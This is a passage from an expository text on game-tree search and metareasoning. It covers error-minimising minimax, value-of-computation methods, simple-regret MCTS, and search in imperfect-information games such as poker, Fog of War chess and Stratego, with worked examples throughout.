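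Their own method, *error-minimising minimax*, keeps a value and an error rate for each position. It takes the value from search or from direct evaluation, whichever has the lower error rate. Suppose White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and every direct estimate has a 10 percent error rate. After White's first move, both replies look won for White. The search result is wrong if either estimate is wrong, which has a 19 percent chance, so the program keeps its direct estimate of "win" at 10 percent. After the second move, one reply looks won for Black and the other for White. The search result is a win for Black, which is wrong only if the first estimate is wrong and the second is right. That chance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent, so the program keeps the search result. White's original position therefore looks won, which is wrong only if both moves actually lose. The chance of that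 is 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1 percent. If the program had used the search result for the first move too, the error rate would have been 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.3 percent.

Zuckerman and colleagues tested this on Pearl's game with 11 moves and a 20 percent error rate. At depth 7, their method made over 20 percent more correct choices than minimax. With a more natural estimate, based on the share of winning squares, it did better than minimax only when at least about half the squares were independent. It also beat minimax at every depth in the modified Kalah, with 10,000 random games for each data point.

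Both Kalah players searched to the same depth, which hides the main drawback of error-minimising minimax. It has to examine the positions that alpha-beta pruning would skip, because it needs them to calculate its error rates. Given equal time instead, minimax with pruning could search up to about twice as deep. Wilson and colleagues expect their method to be at a serious disadvantage in games without pathology. The method also needs to know how often the evaluation function is wrong, and for Kalah the researchers chose this figure by trial and error.

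Eric Baum and Warren Smith went further in the 1990s and replaced the single number with a probability distribution over possible values. Suppose White can reach a position where it will have a choice of two moves, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, independently of the other. Minimax applied to the average estimates values the position at 0. But the probability that at least one move is worth +1 is ¾, so if White can learn the moves' values before choosing, the position is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.5. White should then prefer it to a position known to be worth +0.2, which minimax would choose instead.

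Distributions take more memory and computation than single numbers, and a reply that minimax could safely skip may change the result. The +0.5 also depends on White learning the two moves' values before choosing between them. If White still can't tell the moves apart at that point, the position is worth only 0, and the certain +0.2 was the better choice.

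## What should the agent compute next, and when should it stop?

A player who knows which of her estimates are uncertain can check some of them before she moves. Checking takes time that she may need later in the game, so she has to decide what to check and when to stop.

The economist Herbert Simon began studying decision-makers with limited abilities in the early 1950s. He argued that people and other organisms *satisfice* (a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice"), meaning they accept an option that is good enough rather than look for the best one. A satisficing chess player might set her standard at a 0.55 chance of winning, examine moves one at a time and play the first that meets it. If she would estimate three moves, in order, at 0.48, 0.57 and 0.71, she plays the second without examining the third.

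I. J. Good, who introduced dynamic probability, set a more demanding standard. Schut and Wooldridge explain in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that he called it *type I rationality* when an agent simply maximises expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent wants each result. *Type II rationality* means maximising expected utility after accounting for the resources used in thinking.

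Simon's and Good's standards sometimes lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a player has many moves to examine, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and examining a move reduces her final score by 0.02. If her best move so far is worth x, the next one is better with probability 1 − x, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from examining it is therefore (1 − x)²/2, which exceeds 0.02 only while x is below 0.8. By Good's standard she should satisfice, accepting the first move worth at least 0.8. Simon's rule doesn't specify this threshold. We can calculate it from Good's standard only because we assumed she knows how much each examination reduces her score and how the values are distributed.

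### The value of one computation

In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's standard into a procedure for programs. They treated each piece of computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. Its *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the chosen move, less the cost:

value of computation = expected highest estimate afterwards − highest estimate now − cost

Suppose move A is estimated at 0.60 and move B at 0.50, and one computation will change B's estimate to 0.30 or 0.70 with equal chance. The agent will play A if B's estimate falls and B if it rises, so the expected highest estimate after the computation is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.65, which is 0.05 more than now. The agent should run the computation only if spending the time on it lowers the agent's expected result by less than 0.05.

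B's estimate is 0.50 both before the computation and on average after it. If the agent expected the computation to raise the estimate on average, it should raise the estimate straight away. The computation is useful only because the agent can switch to B if the estimate rises enough.

When B's new estimate x can take many values, with probability density p(x), and α is the estimate of the current best move, Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected gain as

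∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x above α.

A computation about the best move is useful only if it could lower that move's estimate enough to make the agent switch. If it would change A's estimate to 0.40 or 0.80, the agent would switch to B at 0.40 and gain 0.10, so the computation is again worth 0.05, before accounting for the time it takes. If it would change A's estimate only to 0.55 or 0.65, the computation is worth nothing, because the agent would play A in both cases.

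An agent can go wrong by working on whatever is most uncertain. Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that choosing the most informative computation can capture an arbitrarily small share of the available value. Suppose one computation settles a question with two equally likely answers, where a wrong answer loses 0.02. A second settles a question on which the agent is already 90 percent sure, but where a wrong answer loses 1. The first computation yields 1 bit of information and the second about 0.47 bits. But without them the agent would lose an average of 0.01 on the first question and 0.1 on the second, so the second computation is worth ten times as much.

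Tuisov also shows that, leaving aside the resources it uses, a computation never has a negative expected value, because the agent could always ignore the result. This is consistent with Nau's theorem that searching deeper can make the choice worse, because Tuisov's result requires the agent to revise its beliefs correctly, and minimax treats noisy estimates as exact. An agent that knew its error rates would give little weight to a misleading search.

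The agent has to measure what it gains and loses by computing further in the same units, which here are chances of winning. In a game with a clock, time used on this move can't be used on later ones, so the agent loses whatever that time would have added to its chances there. Nobody can calculate this loss exactly during a game, so programmers usually set a fixed estimate per unit of time by experiment.

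### When one step is too few

The formula above values each computation as if it were the last, which can make an agent stop too early. Suppose again that A is estimated at 0.60 and B at 0.50, but now the agent can run two computations, each of which moves B's estimate up or down by 0.08 with equal chance. After one computation, B is at 0.58 or 0.42, so the agent still plays A. Each computation is therefore worth nothing by itself, and an agent that looks only one step ahead runs neither.

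After both computations, B is at 0.66 with probability ¼, at 0.50 with probability ½ and at 0.34 with probability ¼. In the first case the agent gains 0.06 by switching from A to B, so the two computations together raise its expected value by ¼ × 0.06 = 0.015, before subtracting what it loses by running them. An agent that commits to both should run them only if it loses at most 0.0075 per computation. It does better to stop if the first result is bad, since B can then no longer overtake A. It then runs 1.5 computations on average, and the plan is worthwhile if it loses less than 0.01 per computation.

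*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that an agent following the one-step rule may stop too soon but never thinks for too long, because whenever the rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy also continues. The paper also proves that stopping is right if the rule would stop now and in every situation that further computation could lead to. This is why the player in the satisficing example could safely consider only one more examination at a time. The best move found so far can only improve, so once another examination isn't worthwhile, it never will be.

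A *blinkered* policy addresses this by considering any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same move. It would find the 0.015 in our example. In simulations with 25 options, this policy lost less than all the others tested, including the penalty for computing. As that penalty shrank, the one-step rule stopped improving because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

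Even the best policy can occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues give an example with two moves. Move A wins half the time. Move B wins either a third or two thirds of simulated games, and the agent at first considers these rates equally likely. Each simulated win after move B doubles the odds that its rate is two thirds, and each loss halves them.

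If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until wins and losses differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But about once in 1,500 runs, the agent will still be going after nine wins and nine losses. Its simulations have then reduced its payoff by 0.09, which is more than learning the truth about B was worth at the start (0.083). It should still continue, because its beliefs are exactly what they were at the start, when continuing was worthwhile, and it can't get the 0.09 back. On average, though, the best policy never reduces the payoff by more than perfect information would be worth.

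### An Othello program that chose its own search

Russell and Wefald tested their approach in an Othello program called MGSS*. It repeatedly examines the position with the highest value of computation until that value is no longer positive, then plays the move with the highest estimate. It uses Othello statistics about the best next position to predict how an examination might turn out.

The program can skip many examinations without calculating their value in detail. Suppose move A is estimated at 0.60 for White, and Black has three replies to move B, which leave White at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80. B is worth 0.50 because Black would choose the first reply. Even if a closer look raised the estimate for that reply to 1, Black would choose the second and B would be worth 0.55, still less than A. Examining the first reply therefore can't change White's choice, so the program skips it.

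This example also shows the weakness of looking one step ahead. Both of Black's best replies might turn out to be worth more than 0.60 to White, in which case White should play B. But the program will examine neither reply, because examining either one alone appears worthless.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the one-step assumption "untenable in general". But they report that MGSS* clearly beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions.

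Russell soon improved MGSS*, which examined all the replies to a position together. The new version, MGSS2, could examine them one at a time and stop after a few, so it had to allow for the replies it hadn't examined. If each of these has a 20 percent chance of being worse for White than the worst one found so far, and three remain, the chance that at least one is worse is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. MGSS2 therefore gives the position a lower value for White than that of the worst reply it has examined.

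MGSS2 played alpha-beta searches of two depths, again with the same evaluation function on both sides. The games started from random positions:

| Depth of alpha-beta | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Russell called these results preliminary. If two players were equal, a given one would still score 6–2 or better about one time in seven, so the wins don't show that MGSS2 was stronger. He had also adjusted its penalty for time until it played at least as well as its opponent. Strikingly, it needed to examine only about a sixtieth as many positions to match the deeper search.

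A count of positions leaves out the time MGSS2 spent deciding which ones to examine. Alpha-beta spends very little time deciding and can examine far more positions per second. Logistello, a 1990s Othello program much stronger than any human, used alpha-beta.

### Only the final move counts

The slot-machine problem behind UCT is called a *bandit problem*. The gambler wins or loses money on every pull, so testing a poor machine is expensive. An agent that simulates a move uses only time, whether the move is good or poor, and is rewarded only for the move it finally plays.

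Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, describe the difference in terms of regret, how far a choice falls short of the best one. The gambler should minimise *cumulative regret*, the total over all pulls, while the game player should minimise *simple regret*, the regret of the final choice alone. They cite a result by Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz that in many cases lower cumulative regret means higher simple regret.

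For example, suppose simulations of A win 60 percent of the time and simulations of B win 50 percent. With 10,000 simulations and an exploration constant of 1, UCT gives A about 9,460 and B about 540. The typical error in the difference between the two averages is then about 0.022, compared with 0.010 if each move got 5,000 simulations. A gambler would be right to favour A so heavily. But the player wants to know which move is better, and after thousands of simulations of A, she learns almost nothing from another one.

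Splitting simulations evenly wastes many of them when there are many hopeless moves, so Tolpin and Shimony tried rules between an even split and UCT. One gives half the simulations to the move that currently looks best and divides the rest equally among the others. Another keeps UCT's formula but replaces the logarithm with a square root, which grows faster and so sends more simulations to moves that look worse. They used these rules only for the agent's first move and kept UCT deeper in the tree, where the agent needs a good estimate of each position's value and favouring the better moves helps produce one.

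With 32 slot machines, both rules produced lower simple regret than the gambler's rule at every number of samples tested. The square-root rule also beat UCT in a planning problem about sailing across a lake and, except with very few simulations, in small artificial trees. None of these tests involved a board game.

They also proposed a rule based on a rough value of computation. Let a be the leader's average result, b the average of another move, and n the number of simulations of that other move so far. The value of simulating it once more is roughly

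(1 − a)/(n + 1) × e^(−2(a − b)²n)

If results lie between 0 and 1, switching can gain at most 1 − a. The formula divides by n + 1 because one more simulation changes the average less as n grows. The last factor shrinks as the other move becomes less likely to be better. For another simulation of the leader, the formula is similar, but b replaces 1 − a and n counts the leader's simulations. If A leads with an average of 0.60 after 100 simulations and B averages 0.50 after 20, another simulation of B is worth about 0.013 and one of A about 0.0007, so the agent simulates B next.

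The formula evaluates one move at a time, but it avoids the worst problem of the one-step rule, which is that the exact one-step value of a simulation is often zero. Results in a game are limited to a fixed range, so a single simulation often can't change which move is leading, whatever its result. Tolpin and Shimony's estimate stays above zero because it uses a generous upper limit for the chance that the leading move changes.

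Hay and colleagues tested a refined version in Go on a 9 by 9 board. They modified a strong program called Pachi to choose which first move to simulate by estimating how much each simulation would be worth, and to use UCT below that. When no simulation was worth more than a fixed threshold, the program moved and saved the unused simulations for later turns. It played against Pachi with ordinary UCT, which could also save unused simulations but kept its own stopping rule.

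With 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64 percent of 1,000 games, a gain of about 100 Elo points. That margin is too large to be due to chance, but 64 percent was the best result among several settings, and this was not Pachi's strongest mode. The advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, where stopping early led to poor moves, and with more, where the saved simulations added little.

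UCT also scores each move from its own record and the total number of visits. No rule that does this can always pick the right computation, as Hay and colleagues show with an example of three moves. The first is worth −1.5 or +1.5 with equal chance, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and the third has a known value. The agent can learn the exact value of either uncertain move by giving up 0.2 in value.

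- If the known move is worth 0, the agent should examine the riskier move. The other uncertain move averages 1 and would remain the best choice even at 0.25, so examining it alone changes nothing. The riskier move may turn out to be worth 1.5, which gives an expected gain of 0.25.
- If the known move is worth 1, examining the safer of the uncertain moves gains 0.375, because the agent can play the known move if the result is 0.25. The riskier move still offers only 0.25.

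Nothing about the two uncertain moves has changed between these cases, yet the agent should examine a different one first.

### Computations after the next move

The agent may also be able to think again after it has moved. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five, where each box holds an unknown amount of money. You choose a room, then take the money from one box in it. The rooms are equally good if you have to pick the box blindly, but the room with five is better if you can look into all its boxes before choosing one. With amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two boxes averages 2/3 and the best of five averages 5/6.

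They use *static* for the value without further thought and *dynamic* for the value with all uncertainty removed before the next choice. An agent that will do some thinking later should expect a value between the two. In the example of Baum and Smith's method, the dynamic value was +0.5 and the static value was 0.

Sezener and Dayan built two programs, one for each of these values, that choose each simulation by how much it should raise that value. They tested both on peg solitaire, a one-player game in which the player removes as many pegs as possible by jumping over them, using a 4 by 4 board with nine randomly placed pegs. With few simulations, the static-value program left the fewest pegs. With many simulations, the dynamic-value program matched the best rival method and beat the others, including UCT and the rule from Hay and colleagues.

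This comparison counts simulations, not time. Sezener and Dayan concede that calculating the values can take a lot of computation and may be worthwhile only when each simulation is slow. The results also don't show how the method would perform in chess or Go, because peg solitaire has no opponent.

Tuisov relates these approaches by deriving UCT from the one-step value of a simulation for the agent's final choice, using two approximations. First, at each position in the tree, the agent considers only which move is best there, ignoring whether the answer could affect its final choice. Second, it replaces the expected gain from examining a move with an optimistic estimate of the move's value. UCT takes little compute because it leaves out a lot, including the value of later computations that a simulation makes possible. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no games.

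### Thinking about how to think

To follow Good's standard, an agent has to work out whether a computation is worth the time it takes. Working that out also takes time, so the agent should first work out whether doing so is worthwhile, and so on without end. This is the *regress objection*. To move at all, the agent has to stop at some level without checking, and then it no longer meets the standard.

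The difficulty arises at the first level. For an agent that has paid for its computations so far, the best expected result from here on is

V = the larger of (a) the highest current estimate and (b) the best available computation's expected V afterwards, less its cost.

Choosing what to compute next and when to stop is again a backward induction problem, with computations in place of moves and the decision to stop in place of the end of the game. Tuisov notes that solving this problem exactly is generally as hard as the original search. Sezener and Dayan point out that looking ahead through sequences of computations also adds another level of reasoning, which itself takes computation.

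One reply is to limit the time spent on *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about what to compute. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide resources between metareasoning and solving the problem. Suppose a player has 60 seconds, and spending x seconds planning her analysis makes each remaining second 1 + x/20 times as productive. She gets the equivalent of (60 − x)(1 + x/20) seconds of unplanned analysis. This is greatest at x = 20, when her 40 remaining seconds are equivalent to 80 unplanned ones. But she can choose 20 seconds only if she already knows how much planning helps, and finding that out would also take time.

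A fixed rule ends the regress during the game. A program that uses UCT follows a short formula without calculating whether the formula is worth using. Satisficing works the same way once the player has a standard for what is good enough. The rule can also come from experience. Hay and colleagues ran trial games of Go to set how much expected benefit would justify a simulation, and MGSS* relied on statistics collected before play. Such an agent falls short of type II rationality, since it never checks its rule and the rule will sometimes be wrong. It may still win more games than an agent that spends half its time checking its rule.

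A program has *bounded optimality* if it does at least as well as any other program could on the same machine in the same environment, counting all the time it uses. Schut and Wooldridge trace the idea to work by Russell and others in 1993. Suppose a designer has one program that estimates the value of every computation and another that follows UCT. She runs both in a thousand games at tournament speed and keeps the one that scores higher. Each score already reflects the time spent on metareasoning, so she doesn't need a separate theory of how much metareasoning is right.

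This answers the objection for the program, which only has to run well. The designer still has to decide when to stop trying new programs, and she can't compare all possible ones. But she can spend months on the search without using any time on the game clock, and the work can benefit every game the program will play. The program she chooses may play badly if it later runs on a different machine, with a different time limit, or against unfamiliar opponents.

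## What changes when part of the position is hidden?

A poker player can't see her opponent's cards. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player sees where the opponent's 40 pieces stand but not which piece is which. The rules determine what can happen from each position, but the player doesn't know which position she is in. The positions that look the same to her form an *information set*, and she has to choose her move the same way in each of them.

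She may also have to choose at random. If she bets only when her cards are good, her opponent will fold whenever she bets. A strategy in such games therefore gives a probability for each move in each information set.

### Three first moves worth nothing

Even perfect knowledge of the values may not be enough to choose well. Brown, Sandholm and Amos show this in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) with a version of rock-paper-scissors. The winner takes one point from the loser, or two if either of them played scissors. The first player writes down her choice and covers it, and the second player then chooses without seeing it. These are the first player's results:

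| First player | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.2. Against a second player who does this, the first player's moves are worth:

- rock: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0
- paper: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0
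- scissors: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0

A chess player who knew the true value of every position one move away could play perfectly. Here, the first player looks one move ahead and finds that all three moves have a value of zero. Based on those values, she has no reason to prefer the right mixture to playing rock every time. But if she always plays rock, the second player can switch to paper and win a point per game. The values are correct only while he keeps to his equilibrium mixture, and whether he should depends on how she plays.

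### Solving each hidden arrangement separately

A program could list everything that might be hidden, solve each case as if it were visible, and average the results. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and is equally likely to show heads or tails. The program can take 0.6 points for certain, or guess the coin and score 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When each case is solved as if the coin were visible, the best guess scores 1, so the average is 1 and the program guesses. But the program can't see the coin, so a guess is worth only 0.5 on average, and it should have taken the 0.6.

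The average is too high because it combines a guess of heads in one case with a guess of tails in the other, which she could do only if she knew which case she was in. Researchers call this error *strategy fusion*. It also makes information look worthless. If she could give up 0.1 points to look under the cup, she would end up with 0.9, the best result available. The program never chooses to look, because it already values a blind guess at 1.

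A program can make the same mistake about what its opponent knows. If it assumed that the second player in rock-paper-scissors could see the first move, it would value rock at −1 for the first player and the other two moves at −2, so it would always play rock. A program that assumes its opponent sees everything has no reason to bluff. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) mentions earlier methods for hidden-information chess that made this assumption.

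### How much a strategy can lose

The *exploitability* of a strategy is how far its average score falls below the game's value when the opponent plays the best response to it. Our rock-paper-scissors game has a value of 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because the best response is paper. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 1/3, because an opponent who always plays rock wins two points from scissors a third of the time and loses one point to paper a third of the time. The equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0.

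Calculating this figure exactly requires finding the best response to the strategy in every information set. That response depends on how likely each hidden arrangement is after each sequence of moves, so the calculation has to cover the whole game. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, which makes an exact calculation infeasible. Researchers can instead train an attacking program, as others did against KataGo. If the attacker wins 0.3 points per game on average, the exploitability is at least 0.3. If the attacker fails to win points, a better one might still succeed.

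A match measures how a strategy does against particular opponents, rather than how exploitable it is. Always playing rock wins two points per game against someone who always plays scissors. The equilibrium mixture averages 0 against every opponent in this game, so nobody can exploit it, but it would never win a long match by much. A match gives better evidence of exploitability if the opponent has the time and a reason to look for weaknesses, and if the program doesn't change its strategy in the meantime.

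### Giving values to probabilities

One way to repair lookahead is to estimate the value of what both players can see *together with the probabilities of what they can't*. Suppose the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. If the second player knows these probabilities but not her actual choice, and answers as well as possible, her expected result is

V(r, p, s) = the smallest of p − 2s, 2s − r and 2r − 2p.

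The three terms are her results against rock, paper and scissors. V is −1/3 if she plays each move with equal probability, and −1 if she always plays rock. It reaches its maximum of 0 only when she plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so a player who looks one move ahead using V finds the right strategy.

*DeepStack: Expert-Level Artificial Intelligence in Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2017) introduced a poker program that works this way, and Noam Brown and others described another, ReBeL, in 2020. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible hands. A neural network receives the visible cards, the bets and each player's probability of holding each hand, and returns a value for every hand. DeepStack's developers trained its networks on randomly generated situations that they had solved, while ReBeL learned from situations that came up as it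 played itself. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a single program that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so the value of the public situation is the value of the position.

The probabilities depend on how the players have been choosing their moves, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out for value functions of this kind. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand half the time, always bets with it, and also bets with half of his weak hands. After he bets, the probability that he is strong is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. If he bluffs with all his weak hands instead, it is 1/2. The visible situation is the same in both cases, but calling his bet is worth more in the second.

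### Finding the mixture

The program also needs a way to find good mixtures. DeepStack and ReBeL use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, in which two simulated players play each other repeatedly and track their regrets. A player's regret for a move is the total she would have earned by always playing it, minus what she earned. In each round, she chooses each move that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret.

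If both players start our game with equal probabilities, rock would have earned 1/3 more than the mixture, paper 1/3 less and scissors the same. Both therefore play rock in the second round. Against rock, paper would have earned a point more, so in the third round they play rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. In the fourth they play only paper, and in the fifth they play paper with probability 0.6 and scissors with probability 0.4. The strategies keep cycling, but their average over all rounds approaches 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. Each player's average regret shrinks towards 0, meaning that no fixed choice would have done noticeably better. In a two-player zero-sum game, this makes the average strategies an approximate equilibrium.

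In a longer game, each information set has its own regrets. The method weights them by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead there, and leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier moves, which is why the regrets are called "counterfactual". If it included them, a player who had stopped making a certain move would never learn how to play well after it. At the search limit, the program gets its values from the network, using the current round's probabilities.

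Re-solving the rest of a game after every move creates another problem. Suppose a program assumes that its opponent never bluffs. It will then treat every bet as proof of a strong hand and fold. This is the right response to the assumed strategy, but it gives the opponent a reason to start bluffing. Programs prevent this by giving the opponent an extra choice in the game they re-solve, one of the "gadgets" discussed in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021). With any hand, the opponent may stop and take what that hand would have earned against the program's previous plan. The program then looks for a new plan that gives no hand more than this. If it finds one, the opponent gains nothing by changing how he reaches this point, and the new plan is no easier to exploit than the old one.

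DeepStack beat a group of professional players, although Brown and colleagues point out that they were not among the best, and that DeepStack never beat the strongest earlier programs despite more than a million processor-core hours of training. (Brown and Sandholm had built a rival program, Libratus.)

The larger difficulty is that methods of this kind need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). A program can keep a table of probabilities for 1,326 hands, but not for 10³³ arrangements of Stratego pieces.

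### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues instead keep single positions at the search limit but give each one several values. When the search stops, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the game, and each strategy gives the position a different value. The opponent must choose the same strategy in all the positions he can't tell apart.

In rock-paper-scissors, the strategies are "play rock", "play paper" and "play scissors", and the values are the columns of the table of results. The first player looks for the mixture with the best worst-case result across the columns, which is to play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.2.

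The choice of opponent strategies to include matters a great deal. If we leave out "play scissors", her best mixture becomes 0.8 paper and 0.2 scissors, which earns 0.4 points per game against either rock or paper. But an opponent who plays scissors takes 1.6 points per game from her, more than he could have won if she had always played rock.

Brown and colleagues prove that if the opponent has enough strategies, the solution is part of a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each strategy would earn against its own equilibrium play after the search limit. In practice, the agent estimates this from a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game computed in advance. The researchers created more strategies for the opponent by altering his part of the blueprint, for example by making him ten times as likely to fold. They also added his best responses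 to the agent's solutions.

In poker, four strategies were enough in the second round of betting and ten in the first. These still give the opponent many options, because he chooses separately in each information set at the limit. With ten strategies and 100 information sets, he has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The resulting program ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and beat two earlier top programs. This is good evidence that the method saves computation, but it doesn't prove that the chosen strategies covered every good reply.

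### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the king. A million positions, and sometimes a billion, may be consistent with what a player knows. Zhang and Sandholm built the program Obscuro for this game.

The poker methods have to consider an even larger set of positions. It includes positions that a player has ruled out if her opponent might think she still considers them possible, and so on through further levels of what each player knows about the other. This set never exceeds about 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player Texas hold'em, but it can reach 10¹⁸ positions in Fog of War chess.

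Obscuro never builds that set. On each turn it does the following:

1. It updates a list of all positions consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and picks a few hundred at random.
2. It combines them with the game tree from its previous turn. It removes a position if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position isn't the real one.
3. It uses a form of counterfactual regret minimisation to find an approximate equilibrium for this partial game.
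4. It adds new positions where the current strategies lead, then returns to the third step until time runs out.
5. It chooses at random among at most three of the most probable moves, or just plays the most probable one.

Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the second step can discard positions that matter, so Obscuro is not guaranteed to play an equilibrium. It also gives each new position a single value from Stockfish 14, which evaluates the position as if both players could see it. This can fail badly when a hidden choice at the search limit decides the game, as in rock-paper-scissors. Obscuro does account for hidden information within its tree, so it ignores only what remains hidden beyond the tree. Zhang and Sandholm think Stockfish's values are good enough here because the game resembles ordinary chess, and they don't expect the approach to carry over directly to more complex games.

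The researchers ran three matches:

| Opponent | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best earlier program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| human players of varied strength | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| top-ranked human player | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The results exclude another 17 games against the varied group, for example because a player disconnected or lost on purpose. Two equal players would produce a margin of at least 16–4, in either direction, about 1.2 percent of the time, so Obscuro was very probably stronger than the top-ranked player at this fast speed, where each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Their match took place over two days, so he could study the first ten games overnight, but one night is a short time to find a systematic weakness.

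Zhang and Sandholm also tested a version of the program that used a simple count of material and visible squares instead of Stockfish's evaluation. It scored only 18 percent against the full version but 55 percent against the best earlier program, so the improved search contributed a lot by itself.

Limiting the random choice to three moves had a surprisingly large effect, with the full program scoring 70 percent against a version that could choose more freely. A likely reason is that an unfinished calculation leaves some probability on poor moves, and the limit removes it. However, the limit also makes the program more predictable, which might make it easier to exploit. This match didn't test that, because the opposing version wasn't designed to detect patterns.

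### Ataraxos and Stratego

In Stratego, players arrange their pieces in secret. When one piece attacks another, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the higher-ranking one captures the other. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Google DeepMind (2022) considered tree search too hard to scale to this game, and its program DeepNash relied on learning alone. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a website, but Sokota and colleagues argue that its opponents there were far below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine.

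Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which both learns and searches. It trained by playing itself, with one network arranging the pieces and another moving them. The simulated rock-paper-scissors players kept cycling from rock to paper to scissors, and ordinary self-play can cycle the same way. Ataraxos dampens these cycles. Early in training, it makes large changes to its strategy but is strongly penalised for playing too predictably. Both the changes and the penalty shrink later.

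Training Ataraxos took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and training a further network took four days on four of them. At 2025 prices, this costs less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The DeepNash estimate relies partly on one developer's memory of the training time, and the Ataraxos figure covers a single successful run, not the experiments that led to it. These uncertainties are too small to account for the gap. Ataraxos also needed far fewer practice games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

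The additional network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. It was trained on games Ataraxos played against itself, where the true arrangement is known. It predicts the first hidden piece from everything a player has seen, then the second from the same information and its prediction for the first, and so on. This produces complete arrangements in proportion to their likelihood, without a table listing all 10³³ possible arrangements.

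To choose a move, Ataraxos generates a number of such arrangements. In each one, it tries every legal move and plays on for 39 more single moves, with its move network playing both sides. The network then estimates the value of each final position, and Ataraxos uses the average of these estimates as the move's value. This avoids strategy fusion because the simulated players choose using only what they could have seen.

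Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the highest average. If the network gives a move probability π and the search gives it value q, the new probability is proportional to

(e^q × ρ^0.002 × π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

where ρ is the probability of the move under nearly random play. Suppose there are two moves with equal ρ, the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the search finds B better by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1. The probability of B rises to about 0.63. The search therefore changes the strategy without discarding what the network learned.

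Tests with parts removed show how much this caution matters:

| Version | Elo rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| move network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| search assuming the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| search that ignores the network's probabilities | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The last version is much weaker than playing without search because, Sokota and colleagues explain, it exploits quirks in the network's play that other opponents don't share. The learned model of hidden pieces appears to help, though the ranges for the second and third versions overlap slightly.

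Much of a program's strength is already in its trained network. Learning alone has also been enough to produce a strong player of Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a self-taught program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. *Nature* published the research in its issue of 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). If the games had been independent, a player equal to Niemeijer would have done this well fewer than three times in 10,000. Sokota and colleagues admit that the games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could adapt as the match went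 on.

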